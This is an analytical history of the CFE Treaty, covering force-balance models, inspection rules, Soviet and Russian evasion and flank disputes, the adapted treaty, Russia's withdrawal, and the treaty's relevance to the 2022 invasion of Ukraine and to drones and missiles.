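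In the 1988 case, the Pact attacked after about two weeks of mobilisation, with a lead of 1.65 to 1. The treaty thinned NATO's defence by about 14 per cent, but it also removed the Pact's lead, which mattered more. With deeper cuts on both sides, the attacker gained more ground than under the treaty, but still less than in 1988. In the model, the defence did not suddenly collapse at any point as NATO's army shrank, provided that NATO defended in greater depth, kept more units in reserve and counterattacked more often.

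This is useful evidence against a fixed minimum, but it comes from a model. Biddle and colleagues tested their equations against JANUS, a more detailed combat simulation, not against real battles. They also assumed that both sides would choose the best possible tactics, which was generous to NATO, whose sixteen national armies had their own doctrines.

RAND's own estimates also depended heavily on tactics. In *Variables Affecting Central-Region Stability* (1989), Davis, Howe and colleagues calculated that NATO needed to hold only about 60 per cent of its 750-kilometre front in strength, because the rest was hard to attack across. At one division for every 25 kilometres, NATO needed 18 full-strength divisions at the front, plus nine in reserve, for a total of 27. Biddle and colleagues report that a simulated defence with 27 divisions stopped the Pact at the river Weser. When NATO had only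 18 and the two sides were at parity, the Pact advanced about 300 kilometres in three weeks. But 18 divisions were enough if NATO fell back to the Weser at the start, or if it began moving its reserves before the attack.

Davis later put the minimum at 22 to 27 of these divisions, with about 6,600 to 8,100 tanks. The treaty allowed NATO 7,500 active tanks in the central zone alone, as well as stored tanks and reinforcements from Britain and France. Its limits therefore did not push NATO below RAND's minimum. Before RAND's work, many planners had thought NATO needed about 40 divisions and could cut its forces by only about 5 per cent.

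Joshua Epstein, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, was more optimistic about deep cuts. In *Conventional Force Reductions*, Epstein (1990) used his own dynamic model and found that the Pact's unilateral cuts would improve NATO's security, the treaty would improve it further, and halving both sides' remaining forces in a possible later treaty would improve it again. Biddle and colleagues agreed that the treaty would improve NATO's security but found that halving the forces afterwards would help the attacker.

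### The same tanks also defend

Tanks are among the best weapons against other tanks, so a limit on them also weakens the defender. Robert Blackwill, a former American ambassador to the troop talks, and James Thomson of RAND answered this objection in *A Countdown for Conventional Arms Control* (1987), before the CFE talks began. They argued that NATO needed tanks largely because the Pact had so many, and that NATO could manage with fewer if the Pact gave up most of its lead. They proposed a ceiling of 20,000 tanks for each alliance, as NATO did in 1989. They also wanted to limit artillery, because infantry could break through without tanks if artillery had first blown holes in the defence.

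This answer works well for tanks that defend against other tanks, but less well for counterattacks, which need tanks whatever weapons the invader uses. In the model by Biddle and colleagues, counterattacks became more important as both armies shrank, because a thin defence could not stop the attacker at the border. Deeper cuts would therefore have made a defender rely more on mobile armoured units, the same units it would need for an invasion.

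Davis would also have chosen some of the other categories differently. He advised against severe limits on attack helicopters and lightly armoured personnel carriers, which help a defender move quickly but are very vulnerable behind enemy lines. He suggested limiting mobile air defences instead, presumably because an advancing army needs them to protect its columns from aircraft. The treaty limited attack helicopters and personnel carriers but not mobile air defences.

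A defender could make up for some lost tanks with obstacles, which the treaty did not limit. A country could build them without threatening its neighbours, since minefields cannot be used to invade. Biddle and colleagues cite a 1978 US Army estimate that minefields, camouflage and protective construction could more than double the attacker's losses relative to the defender's at a given speed. In their model, the attacker slowed down to clear the obstacles. With the most extensive barriers and a fairly thin defence, its best speed fell from 1.6 kilometres an hour to 0.9, which gave the defender's reserves more time to arrive.

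### Forces that could come back

Davis thought the treaty's biggest problem was the equipment that Moscow had moved beyond the Urals. He warned that the Soviet Union or Russia would still have an army large enough to re-enter Eastern Europe, and perhaps to threaten Western Europe if NATO cut its own forces too far. In the model by Biddle and colleagues, the attacker gained the most ground, 116 kilometres, when NATO halved its forces and the Soviet Union did not. Reinforcements from beyond the Urals could have created a similar imbalance.

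The CBO thought such a return would be difficult. The forces would have to travel more than 1,500 miles to reach NATO's eastern border, and until then someone would have to maintain their weapons in a region with few military units. They would also have to cross countries that had just asked the Soviet army to leave and might fight it. Davis agreed that their supply lines would be long and vulnerable, especially to air attack.

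NATO also benefited from the lack of limits outside Europe, which left American territory unrestricted. Jenonne Walker, who had chaired the group of officials that developed Washington's position, wrote in a letter to the Senate that every important omission from the treaty was made because the United States did not want to accept similar limits on its own forces.

### What remained of the ability to attack

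The limits alone did not remove the ability to launch a large-scale offensive. Biddle estimated that if the Pact had survived, it could still have taken about 31 kilometres of West German territory, less than half as much as in 1988. With the Pact gone, the estimated gain was so small that an attack on NATO would have made little military sense. By that standard, the treaty and the political changes together met the goal, as long as NATO did not disarm much faster than the Soviet Union.

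Surprise attack is harder to judge, because none of these estimates covered an attack without mobilisation by the units already at the border. The Soviet withdrawal probably did more than the treaty to remove that danger, because Soviet forces would then have to cross Poland before reaching West Germany, with little chance of surprise. Walker put the number of Soviet tanks in central Europe at about 9,000 when the talks began. The treaty would have allowed 3,500 active ones to stay, but the CBO expected all Soviet forces to be gone by 1994.

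The treaty helped prevent surprise mainly by making a return to those positions a visible breach. Walker argued that no Soviet government could hope to attack NATO successfully without first rebuilding its forces in violation of the treaty, "in ample time for NATO to react". How much that time would help depended on what the warning revealed. In Biddle's model, 36 hours' notice of where the attack would come removed almost all of the disadvantage of a thinner defence. But the treaty's inspections and notifications were much better suited to showing that preparations had begun than to showing where the attack would come.

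The Soviet Union's neighbours gained less than NATO did. By Walker's figures, the Soviet Union had 13,400 tanks in its four western districts when the talks began and could now keep 6,300 active ones there. This limit was still higher than the combined limit for Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, which no longer had an alliance to defend them. Walker acknowledged that the remaining Soviet force could still threaten the nearest countries, but saw no plausible formula that would have given such a large country an army as small as theirs. The CBO, RAND and Biddle had all asked whether Moscow could defeat NATO, but had not estimated whether it could defeat a neighbour fighting alone.

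## Checking, evading and revising the limits, 1990 to 1999

On 18 November 1990, the day before the CFE Treaty was signed, delegates met in the Hofburg Palace in Vienna to exchange books listing each country's military units and the treaty-limited weapons they held. The member states would repeat this exchange every December. According to the Federation of American Scientists, within days several governments suspected that the Soviet books left out tens of thousands of weapons.

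### What inspectors could check

The treaty provided for four kinds of inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, the American government's commentary, explains them.

| Inspection | What it covered | Could the country refuse? | Was there a quota? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared site | Units, depots and airfields reported as holding limited weapons | No | Yes |
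| Challenge | Any other place in the area of application, up to 65 square kilometres | Yes | Yes |
| Reduction | Destruction or conversion of surplus weapons | No | No |
| Certification | Conversion of some helicopters and training aircraft to unlimited types | No | No |

Each country's inspection quota depended on how many units and facilities with treaty-limited weapons it had declared. In the first 120 days after the treaty took effect, each country had to accept inspections of up to 20 per cent of these sites. The rate fell to 10 per cent a year during the three years of destruction, when inspectors could also watch weapons being cut up. It rose to 20 per cent for another 120 days to check the results, and then settled at 15 per cent a year.

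Challenge inspections counted toward the same quota as inspections of declared sites. A country with 100 declared units and facilities had to accept 20 inspections in the first 120 days, and no more than three of those could be challenges. If it refused a challenge, it had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no weapons limited by the treaty. A country hiding tanks could therefore keep inspectors out, but other countries would then know which area to watch by satellite. From July 1992 to March 1996, the United States led 116 inspections of declared sites and only 16 challenge inspections, according to figures published by the Federation of American Scientists.

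The United States wanted thorough inspections but had secrets to protect. It had forces, equipment and facilities at more than 1,500 sites in Europe, and early drafts of the rules would have opened all of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Liaison Officer Requirement* describes the compromise that the United States proposed in March 1990 with NATO's support. Inspectors could look into a building through an open door, but they could go in only if the door measured more than two metres. They also had no right to look inside a container or under a cover if the object measured two metres or less in every dimension, because no weapon limited by the treaty was that small.

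A country could also declare a building or a piece of equipment a "sensitive point" and keep inspectors away from it. It then had to say whether any weapons limited by the treaty were there. If so, it had to show them or otherwise satisfy the inspectors that it had declared the right number. These rules protected secrets and kept the count reliable, but only because tanks, guns and aircraft are large.

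Inspectors still argued with their hosts over where a site ended. At Novyy, a Russian base, escorts gave an American team a diagram whose boundary followed roads well inside the fence. The team's leader responded with a map made from overhead photographs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site Access*.

Such disputes were fairly minor. According to *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner 1997), member states carried out 2,351 inspections between July 1992 and November 1995. The inspections turned up no serious difficulties or signs of violations, apart from isolated cases and the war zones of the Caucasus, which inspectors could not safely visit. NATO's members planned their inspections together and shared the results. The eastern countries worked separately. On average, they received more than twice as many inspections as they conducted,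 and four of them conducted none.

The worst disputes were about weapons that a government had moved out of the inspectors' reach or openly refused to count.

### 57,300 weapons beyond the Urals

The Soviet Union had removed most of its ground weapons from the area of application before it signed. The Federation of American Scientists gives these figures for its holdings there:

| | July 1988 | August 1990 | November 1990 |
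|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 |

The army had destroyed, exported or converted some of the missing weapons. It had moved about 57,300 items east of the Urals, according to FAS. This was legal, since no treaty yet existed, but it greatly reduced what the Soviet Union would have to destroy. Each country's required cuts depended on its holdings within the area of application at signature, so a tank moved east of the Urals in October 1990, before the signing, did not count.

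The effect was greatest for artillery. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*, the Soviet Union had more than 42,000 pieces in the area in 1988, but the treaty required it to destroy only 763.

Moscow had other reasons to move the weapons. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee attributed the transfers partly to Gorbachev's unilateral cuts and partly to agreements with Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany, which wanted Soviet forces to leave. But it also concluded that the Soviet military was trying to avoid the treaty's destruction requirements. Before the signing, the Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* complained that Moscow would now destroy less than half of what the West had expected. A defender of the treaty told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that the fate of these weapons was "the lesser issue", because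 they would be gone from Europe either way.

The defender was right about surprise attack, because tanks in Siberia were too far away to take part in one. But the critics had the better case about a later large-scale offensive, because weapons in a depot, unlike destroyed ones, could be brought back.

The other governments learned of the transfers mainly from Soviet officials. General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, described many of them at a Pentagon press conference in early October 1990, and on 13 October Shevardnadze sent Baker a letter with detailed figures. American intelligence agencies had nevertheless lost track of the weapons. The Soviet declaration listed 20,000 to 40,000 fewer items than the agencies had estimated. Three months later they had cut the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000, according to the CBO. The Soviet declaration had been much more accurate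 than the American estimate.

The transfers also reduced the number of inspections. In early October Grinevsky had told other negotiators that the Soviet Union would have 1,600 units and facilities open to inspection at signature. The Soviet books listed fewer than 1,000. At the initial rate of 20 per cent, that meant fewer than 200 inspections instead of 320.

A limit on weapons in a particular place gives their owner a reason to move them out, and the long negotiations gave the Soviet army time to do so. The negotiators could have based the cuts on holdings at an earlier date, such as March 1989, when the talks opened. But the two alliances disagreed about how many weapons each had then, and nobody had the right to inspect them.

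### Three divisions join the navy

The Soviet data also revealed that the army had transferred three motorised rifle divisions to the navy, where they became naval infantry and part of a new coastal defence force. The CBO estimated the disputed equipment at about 3,500 items. By later Soviet figures, the naval units had 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, or 3,738 in all. The Soviet Union also left out about 1,700 armoured personnel carriers that belonged to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated its land-based nuclear missiles. It said those vehicles were for internal security.

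Soviet officials argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces, which the mandate had left out at NATO's insistence. They had some reason to hope this argument would succeed, since the negotiators had just agreed to deal with land-based naval aircraft outside the treaty. But the treaty's counting rule covered weapons of the types it limited on land in the area of application, whichever service had them. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet interpretation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*, they found no basis for it in the treaty's text or the negotiating record.

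The naval transfer involved far fewer weapons than the move beyond the Urals, yet it delayed the treaty for longer. The weapons sent east were at least far from the front, while the three divisions stayed in Europe and could still fight on land. If the other states had accepted the transfer, Moscow could have exempted more divisions by assigning them to the navy too, without moving any tanks.

Even under the American interpretation, the Soviet army gained some benefit from the transfer. Weapons in naval infantry units counted towards the limits, but the units were not open to inspections of declared sites. Inspectors could visit them only through challenge inspections, which the Soviet Union could refuse.

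### The settlement of June 1991

In December 1990 Woolsey flew to Moscow to see the Soviet defence minister, Marshal Dmitry Yazov. Yazov refused to count the naval units, and Woolsey told him that the United States would accept this "over my dead body". On 14 February 1991 the Soviet Union submitted corrected data that still left out almost 5,500 items. Baker announced the same day that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. In March the Soviet foreign minister asked Baker to reconsider, and Baker replied that only one of the 22 countries that had signed the treaty had changed the rules.

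The treaty could not enter into force until every signatory ratified it, so Washington could hold out for as long as Gorbachev wanted the treaty. In May Gorbachev sent Moiseyev to Washington with orders "not to come home without this problem being resolved", according to the Jamestown Foundation. Yazov had told Moiseyev that any agreement to disarm the naval divisions would be over Yazov's dead body.

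On 14 June, the Soviet government presented a legally binding declaration in Vienna, the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), based on Moiseyev's proposals. The naval units kept their weapons, but the Soviet Union had to make equal cuts elsewhere to stay within the treaty's limits. It would destroy or convert half of the extra tanks and artillery within the area of application. It could withdraw the rest beyond the Urals if it destroyed an equal number there. When American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 tanks is 466.5, the Soviet negotiators called destroying half a tank "absurd" and agreed to 467.

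The terms were softer for armoured vehicles. The Soviet Union could turn 753 of them into look-alikes, which the treaty did not limit, by replacing the seats on one side with ammunition racks. The Strategic Rocket Forces could keep up to 1,701 personnel carriers outside the limits. American officials accepted this partly because they worried about the security of Soviet nuclear weapons if the country became unstable.

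Neither government gave up its interpretation of the treaty. The drafters referred throughout to equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", which avoided saying whether the treaty limited it. They also closed the loophole for the future by counting all such weapons on land in the area "irrespective of assignment", with a few listed exceptions. A limit that depends on which organisation owns a weapon is easy to evade, because a government can change the owner on paper.

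In a separate declaration, the *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. The total of 14,500 was about a quarter of the number it had moved there. According to the American commentary, the drafters used "shall" for legal obligations and "will" for political ones. The Urals declaration uses "will", which marks its promise as political, while the statement on naval units uses "shall".

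No inspectors would watch the destruction of equipment beyond the Urals, and the Soviet Union promised only to leave enough evidence for satellites to see. By the deadline Russia had completed about a third of the work, according to Wallner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* reports that a Russian general, Dmitri Kharchenko, blamed the cost and said that weather and neglect had already made the remaining equipment useless. In May 1996 the other states extended the deadline to 2000. They also agreed to count toward the commitment vehicles that had rusted in the open with their hatches and engine covers raised, and Russia let foreign experts examine samples.

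### How much was destroyed

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, before the treaty entered into force. Eight of its successor states had territory in the area of application, and in May 1992 they met in Tashkent to divide the Soviet allowance. The treaty took effect provisionally that July. By December the eight had declared cuts that fell 1,789 tanks and 819 armoured combat vehicles short of the Soviet obligation.

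War caused much of the shortfall. In the Caucasus and Moldova, irregular forces had seized some weapons and the departing Russian army had abandoned others, and no government would accept responsibility for them. Armenia and Azerbaijan wanted credit for tanks they had lost fighting each other, which the treaty did not allow. Dunay, in *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not*, calls the treaty "a document of peace" because its rules were inadequate for violent conflict.

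Most countries nevertheless made their cuts. Estimates of the total run from under 50,000 items to more than 70,000, but they cover different periods and kinds of cuts:

- Wallner counts 47,424 by the deadline of November 1995, including 18,295 tanks. This was 95 per cent of the required cuts.
- President Bill Clinton, in the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997), spoke of "more than 50,000" verified reductions.
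- The member states' own figure in May 1996 was more than 58,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Changes in Europe Influence CFE Treaty Implementation*. It includes cuts made after the deadline, some by countries that were late and some by countries scrapping weapons they no longer wanted. It may also include equipment beyond the Urals.
- Watson (2020) gives more than 70,000 weapons destroyed as a result of the treaty, looking back over three decades.

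Wallner's figure of a little under 50,000 weapons is therefore the best measure of what the treaty itself required. States did not destroy all of these weapons, since the rules allowed conversion to civilian use. Wallner also reports that Germany met a substantial part of its obligation by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies.

Destroying the weapons was expensive. Germany spent more than 100 million marks on its cuts. Belarus halted its cuts in February 1995, saying it would rather sell its surplus tanks than pay to destroy them, and resumed only in October, after Germany promised help.

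Many countries went well below their limits. By November 1995 NATO's members had 14,156 tanks in the area, although their national limits added up to 19,142. The Federation of American Scientists warns against crediting the treaty with these extra cuts, which governments made because the Cold War was over and money was short.

At their first review conference, in May 1996, the member states said that the capability for surprise attack and the danger of large-scale offensive action in Europe had "diminished substantially". The mandate's goal was to eliminate the capability for both.

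### Russia and the flank limits

At Tashkent, Russia received only part of the Soviet allowance for the flank zone, the northern and southern edges of the treaty area. It could have 700 tanks, 580 armoured combat vehicles and 1,280 artillery pieces in active units in the Leningrad and North Caucasus districts together, plus some in storage. The two districts made up more than half of its European territory. Wallner points out that Russia could have put six times as many tanks in the small Kaliningrad region on the Baltic.

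Russia's defence minister, Pavel Grachev, began asking for changes in March 1993. Land that had been in the Soviet interior was now on Russia's border, and there were wars across it in Georgia and between Armenia and Azerbaijan. In September President Boris Yeltsin wrote to Western leaders, and a Russian diplomat argued that international law allowed a state to suspend an obligation after a "radical change of circumstances". Ukraine supported Russia because the flank rule forced it to base 60 per cent of its army on 40 per cent of its territory. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the strongest objections came from Turkey and Norway, which bordered the Russian districts. NATO refused to reopen the treaty while countries were still carrying it out.

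On 10 December 1994 Russia invaded Chechnya, a breakaway republic in the North Caucasus. Within a month it had more than 40,000 soldiers and police there, and by spring its weapons in the region far exceeded the flank limits. In May Turkey threatened to send troops to its own north-eastern border.

NATO then offered to remove some Russian regions from the flank zone, so that weapons there would count towards the more generous limits for the interior. The Los Angeles Times' *Allies Alter Treaty to Save It* described the September 1995 offer as "effectively legitimizing the status quo". Russia wanted more, and it was in breach when the limits took full effect on 17 November 1995.

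Russia also made its excess look smaller by leaving weapons out of its figures. It did not count those held by naval infantry and coastal defence units on the flanks, those of a paratroop regiment with peacekeeping duties, or those in regions that might later leave the zone. Wallner says these and similar omissions distorted the Russian flank data by almost 50 per cent. The Soviet Union had tried to exclude naval units in 1990, then promised in June 1991 to count them.

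The review conference reached a settlement on 31 May 1996. Pskov in the north, and Volgograd, Astrakhan and part of Rostov in the south, left the flank zone, as did Ukraine's Odessa region. The original limits continued to apply to the smaller zone, but Russia had until 31 May 1999 to meet them. Separate caps covered all the Russian territory that had been in the original zone:

| Russian weapons in the original flank zone | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
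|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 limits, including storage | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 | 4,360 |
| Until 31 May 1999 | 1,897 | 4,397 | 2,422 | 8,716 |
| After 31 May 1999 | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 | 7,900 |

The temporary caps matched what Russia said it had on the flanks in January 1996. In return, Russia accepted up to ten extra inspections a year and had to report its flank forces more often.

The largest increase was in armoured combat vehicles. Armies use them to attack, but also need them to move soldiers safely through hostile territory at home. NATO's governments rejected some of Russia's claims, but Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said they agreed that the low limit on these vehicles raised "legitimate questions". The negotiators of 1990 had wanted to guard against an invasion of Norway or Turkey, but the limit applied equally to a force sent to fight a rebellion.

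Four of Russia's smaller neighbours, Georgia, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Moldova, feared that the agreement would let Russia keep troops on their soil without their consent. NATO's members told them they had misread it. But *When the Past Meets the Future* (Zellner and Dunay, 1998) reports that whenever they raised the subject in the Joint Consultative Group, Russia said it would discuss its troops only with each country separately. The four ratified at the last minute, in May 1997, three of them on the final day.

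The flank limit gave Russia's neighbours warning of a build-up but did not stop it, and the other states then raised the limit to fit the forces already there. When the relaxed rules took full effect in 1999, Russia was still about 1,500 weapons over them, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and the member states were already planning a further increase for armoured vehicles.

### Replacing the alliance ceilings

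The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, but the treaty kept the eastern group and its ceilings. This caused few problems until NATO decided to admit Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. One negotiator in Vienna called it "political science fiction" that the new members' tanks would still count towards the ceiling meant to balance NATO's.

Russia wanted to drop the eastern group but keep a collective ceiling for NATO. The allowances of NATO's members, including the three new ones, added up to 22,664 tanks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Endgame*, well above the 20,000 the treaty had allowed each alliance. NATO refused because under a collective ceiling its members would have had to give up some of their weapons each time another country joined. It proposed to abolish the groups and limit each country separately. Russia accepted this in July 1997, and the member states signed an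 adapted treaty in Istanbul in 1999.

The new system gave each country a *national ceiling* on the weapons it could own anywhere in the area of application. It also set a *territorial ceiling* on the ground weapons on a country's soil, whether they belonged to that country or to a foreign army. A country could raise its ceiling only if another country lowered its own.

In 1997, for example, the Czech Republic offered to cut its national ceiling from 952 tanks to 700. If its territorial ceiling stayed at 952, its allies could station 252 tanks there. A neighbour worried about an attack from Czech territory would still know the maximum number of tanks it might face, whoever owned them. In this respect the territorial ceilings improved on the old zones, because they did not depend on which countries were allied.

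But they left no limit on an alliance's total strength, which would grow with every new member. NATO tried to reassure Russia with lower national ceilings. The ceilings proposed for its 19 members totalled 19,096 tanks, which was below the old collective limit, but the members had only 16,540. The United States offered to give up more than half of its allowance of 4,006 tanks, but it had only 846 in Europe. NATO was giving up unused allowances, not weapons. This still had some value because it left the alliance less room to build up its forces later.

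The adapted treaty never entered into force. It needed ratification by all 30 member states, and only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified it, according to RFE/RL. At Istanbul, Russia had also promised to withdraw its forces from Moldova and to set a timetable for closing its remaining bases in Georgia. NATO's members refused to ratify the treaty until Russia kept these promises.

NATO members had a good reason for refusing to ratify the new version of the treaty. The treaty had always required a host country's consent to foreign troops, and ratifying would have meant overlooking a breach of that rule. But their refusal also kept the old alliance ceilings in force, so Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic still belonged to the eastern group on paper after they joined NATO. Russia ratified the new version in 2004 and suspended its participation in the old one in 2007.

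## The treaty's end and the return of large-scale war, 2007 to 2026

### Russia stops applying the treaty

NATO's members had still not ratified the adapted treaty of 1999 when Russia presented six demands at an extraordinary conference in June 2007. According to Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Russia wanted lower total limits for NATO and for the adapted treaty to enter into force or at least apply temporarily. None of the six demands won full support.

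In July 2007 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend the treaty, and the suspension took effect on 12 December. Russia stopped sending detailed data, gave no more notice of changes and ended inspections. It promised to keep reporting its total holdings as a sign of "good will", but other governments could no longer check them on the ground.

Russia's complaint had some substance. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left the treaty's framework when they became independent in 1991, and they joined NATO in 2004. The treaty therefore set no limit on the weapons NATO could station in these three countries, which border Russia. The adapted treaty would have allowed them to join, but Russia had helped to block that treaty by keeping troops in Moldova.

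In August 2008 Russia and Georgia went to war. Russia then recognised the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states and stationed forces there without Georgia's consent (Simonet, 2025, *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*). The 30 members and six newer NATO countries tried to revive the treaty in 2010 and 2011, but they could not agree on what to do about Georgia and Moldova. In November 2011 the United States stopped applying parts of the treaty to Russia, and its allies did the same, though they all continued to apply it to every other member. Russia kept attending the Joint Consultative Group until March 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine.

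### The formal end in 2023

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it had accepted no inspections under the treaty for fourteen years, but it was still legally a member. Putin began the withdrawal process in May 2023. Russia gave the required 150 days' notice on 9 June and left on 7 November.

The notice gave three reasons. New countries had joined NATO without any change to the treaty's two groups, NATO's members had not ratified the adapted treaty, and they had transferred weapons, which Graef takes to mean weapons for Ukraine. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, also pointed to Finland's admission to NATO and the prospect of American troops there. Finland joined because of the invasion, so neither can explain why Russia stopped applying the treaty in 2007.

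On the day Russia left the treaty, NATO announced that its members would suspend it "for as long as necessary". It thought they could not go on keeping to the limits while Russia did not. Turkey said Europe still needed the treaty's basic principles, while Poland said it might withdraw completely. By the end of the year, 19 of the treaty's 29 remaining members had formally reported their suspension. Several planned to go on inspecting each other outside the treaty so that their inspectors would keep their skills.

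### Would compliance have prevented the invasion?

In the first weeks of the war, Russian troops advanced on Kyiv and through north-eastern, eastern and southern Ukraine, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Fact Sheet* (2025). This was the large-scale offensive action that the 1989 mandate was meant to make impossible.

Russia's build-up before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine was visible, although inspectors could have supplied better figures. Tens of thousands of Russian soldiers were already massing on the border on 17 December 2021, when Moscow published two draft agreements containing its security demands (Averre, 2026, *Putin's Ukraine peace plan*). The invasion began 69 days later, which gave Ukraine and its partners more time than the 42 days' notice in the treaty's storage rules.

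Defenders of the treaty can fairly say that its limits did not fail in 2022, because Russia had stopped applying them long before. To help judge whether the limits would have protected Ukraine if Russia had obeyed them, the table compares Russia's limit from 1999 in the original flank zone with what all of Ukraine had before the war. The Ukrainian figures come from *Fact Sheet Istanbul Protocol Draft Agreement of April 15 2022* (2025).

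| | Russian limit in the original flank zone | Ukraine's pre-war holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,800 | 858 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 3,700 | 2,381 |
| Artillery, including rocket launchers | 2,400 | 2,172 |

Russia could keep more weapons in the rest of its European territory and an unlimited number beyond the Urals. It could have obeyed every limit and still outnumbered Ukraine in all three kinds of ground weapon. The treaty did not require countries to own as many weapons as it allowed, and Ukraine had no ally bound to fight for it.

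The goal has held up better for NATO, because Russia has not invaded any member. The treaty is only part of the reason, since NATO also has nuclear weapons and a promise of mutual defence.

Russia attempted a quick conquest of Ukraine in 2022, although it probably wasn't capable of one. Ukrainian counteroffensives took back large areas, and in November 2026 Putin was still demanding parts of four Ukrainian regions that his army had not captured. Limits on weapons can make an attack likely to fail, but they deter only a government that judges its chances correctly.

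### Did the decay of arms control cause the war?

*How conventional arms control failures caused the Russo-Ukraine War* (Lippert, 2024) blames the invasion partly on the collapse of the limits. The article follows Russian policies and proposals from the end of the Cold War to 2022, and considers what might have happened if the agreements had developed differently. In Lippert's account, Moscow saw NATO's military advantage growing as the alliance expanded. Moscow tried to correct the imbalance by revising the CFE Treaty and proposing new agreements, and Putin decided to invade once it was clear that the West would not accept his terms.

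The order of events is right but does not establish the cause. Putin gives much the same explanation, calling the West's refusal to consider his 2021 proposals the main reason for sending in troops, according to ABC News' *Russia dusts off its prewar demands* (2026). A study of Russian proposals and statements will tend to reproduce this explanation whether or not it is true. Ukraine and its allies call the invasion unprovoked.

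The 2021 drafts also went well beyond limits on weapons. They would have barred Ukraine, Georgia and every other former Soviet republic from joining NATO, and kept the alliance's troops out of any area where it had none in 1997. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) suggests that Russia may have seen any loss of influence or control in Ukraine as too great a threat to its core interests. If so, a better balance of tanks between NATO and Russia might not have prevented the war.

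Graef treats the treaty's collapse more as a symptom of a disagreement over Russia's place in Europe. The limits were meant to preserve the military situation of the 1990s while governments gradually built a European order that included Russia. The governments never agreed on Russia's place in that order, and the same disagreement kept them from updating the treaty. This account fits the record better. By the late 1990s NATO's members already had far fewer tanks than their limits allowed, so they could have accepted lower limits without giving up much. The hard disputes were about which countries could join the alliance and whether Russian troops could stay in countries that wanted them to leave.

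### Drones, missiles and the five categories

A new treaty would have to deal with weapons that played little part in 1990. Simonet describes the invasion as a land offensive in the style of the Second World War, with tanks, troop carriers and artillery. Pictures of Russian tanks destroyed by anti-tank missiles have become routine. Simonet also wants any new agreement to cover drones because they have affected the fighting considerably. Graef would add long-range precision weapons, and considers both these and drones increasingly relevant to surprise attack.

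Drones are hard to limit by the methods of the 1990 treaty. Negotiators could probably treat a large armed drone as a kind of combat aircraft. Small drones are harder to limit because factories can replace them quickly and many differ little from civilian models. Many would also fit in the small containers that CFE inspectors had no right to open.

Small drones also do not clearly favour the attacker, because they can find and destroy an advancing column of tanks as well as a defender's guns. A low limit on them might therefore hurt the defender more than the attacker, much as a limit on anti-tank missiles would have in 1990.

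Long-range missiles are easier to count, and governments have limited them before. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but it ended in 2019. Russia has since used a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine, and Ukraine has fired American missiles into Russia.

Missiles undermine the rules on where weapons may be stationed, because they do not have to move forward before an attack. A missile with a range of several thousand kilometres can hit an airfield in central Europe from beyond the Urals. Seizing and holding territory still requires ground forces, so the treaty's weapon categories remain useful for limiting a large-scale offensive. They are much less useful for assessing the opening hours of a surprise attack, when missiles and drones could destroy the aircraft,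 depots and headquarters the defence depends on.

Even for ground forces, equipment counts are now a less reliable measure of strength than they were. The ceilings were based on the assumption that equal numbers of tanks gave two sides roughly equal strength. If one side has many more drones to find and destroy tanks, equal ceilings could leave the other at a serious disadvantage.

### Which agreements have lasted

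Lippert's 2025 doctoral thesis at Leiden University compared the CFE Treaty with 21 other European agreements between rivals, from the peace treaties after the First World War to the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. Of the 22, 13 succeeded, five partly succeeded and four failed. The CFE Treaty scored 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, making it a partial success but closer to failure. The scores reflect how long an agreement lasted, whether it is still in use, and whether its members went to war and why.

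The method, qualitative comparative analysis, looks for combinations of conditions that tend to go with success or failure. Lippert used four:

- a rivalry between great powers;
- numerical limits on a whole country's forces;
- a demilitarised area, such as an island or a buffer zone;
- an outside body with real authority to monitor or enforce the agreement.

The table shows eight of the 22 agreements. "Partly" means that an agreement had a fairly strong outside body, which Lippert scored at 0.7.

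| Agreement | Great-power rivalry | National limits | Demilitarised area | Outside body | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-German naval treaty, 1935 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.6 |
| CFE Treaty, 1990 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.4 |
| Settlement for Germany, 1990 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Balkans, 1996 | No | Yes | No | Partly | 1 |
| Turkish Straits, 1936 | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 |
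| Georgia ceasefire, 2008 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Minsk agreements, 2015 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |

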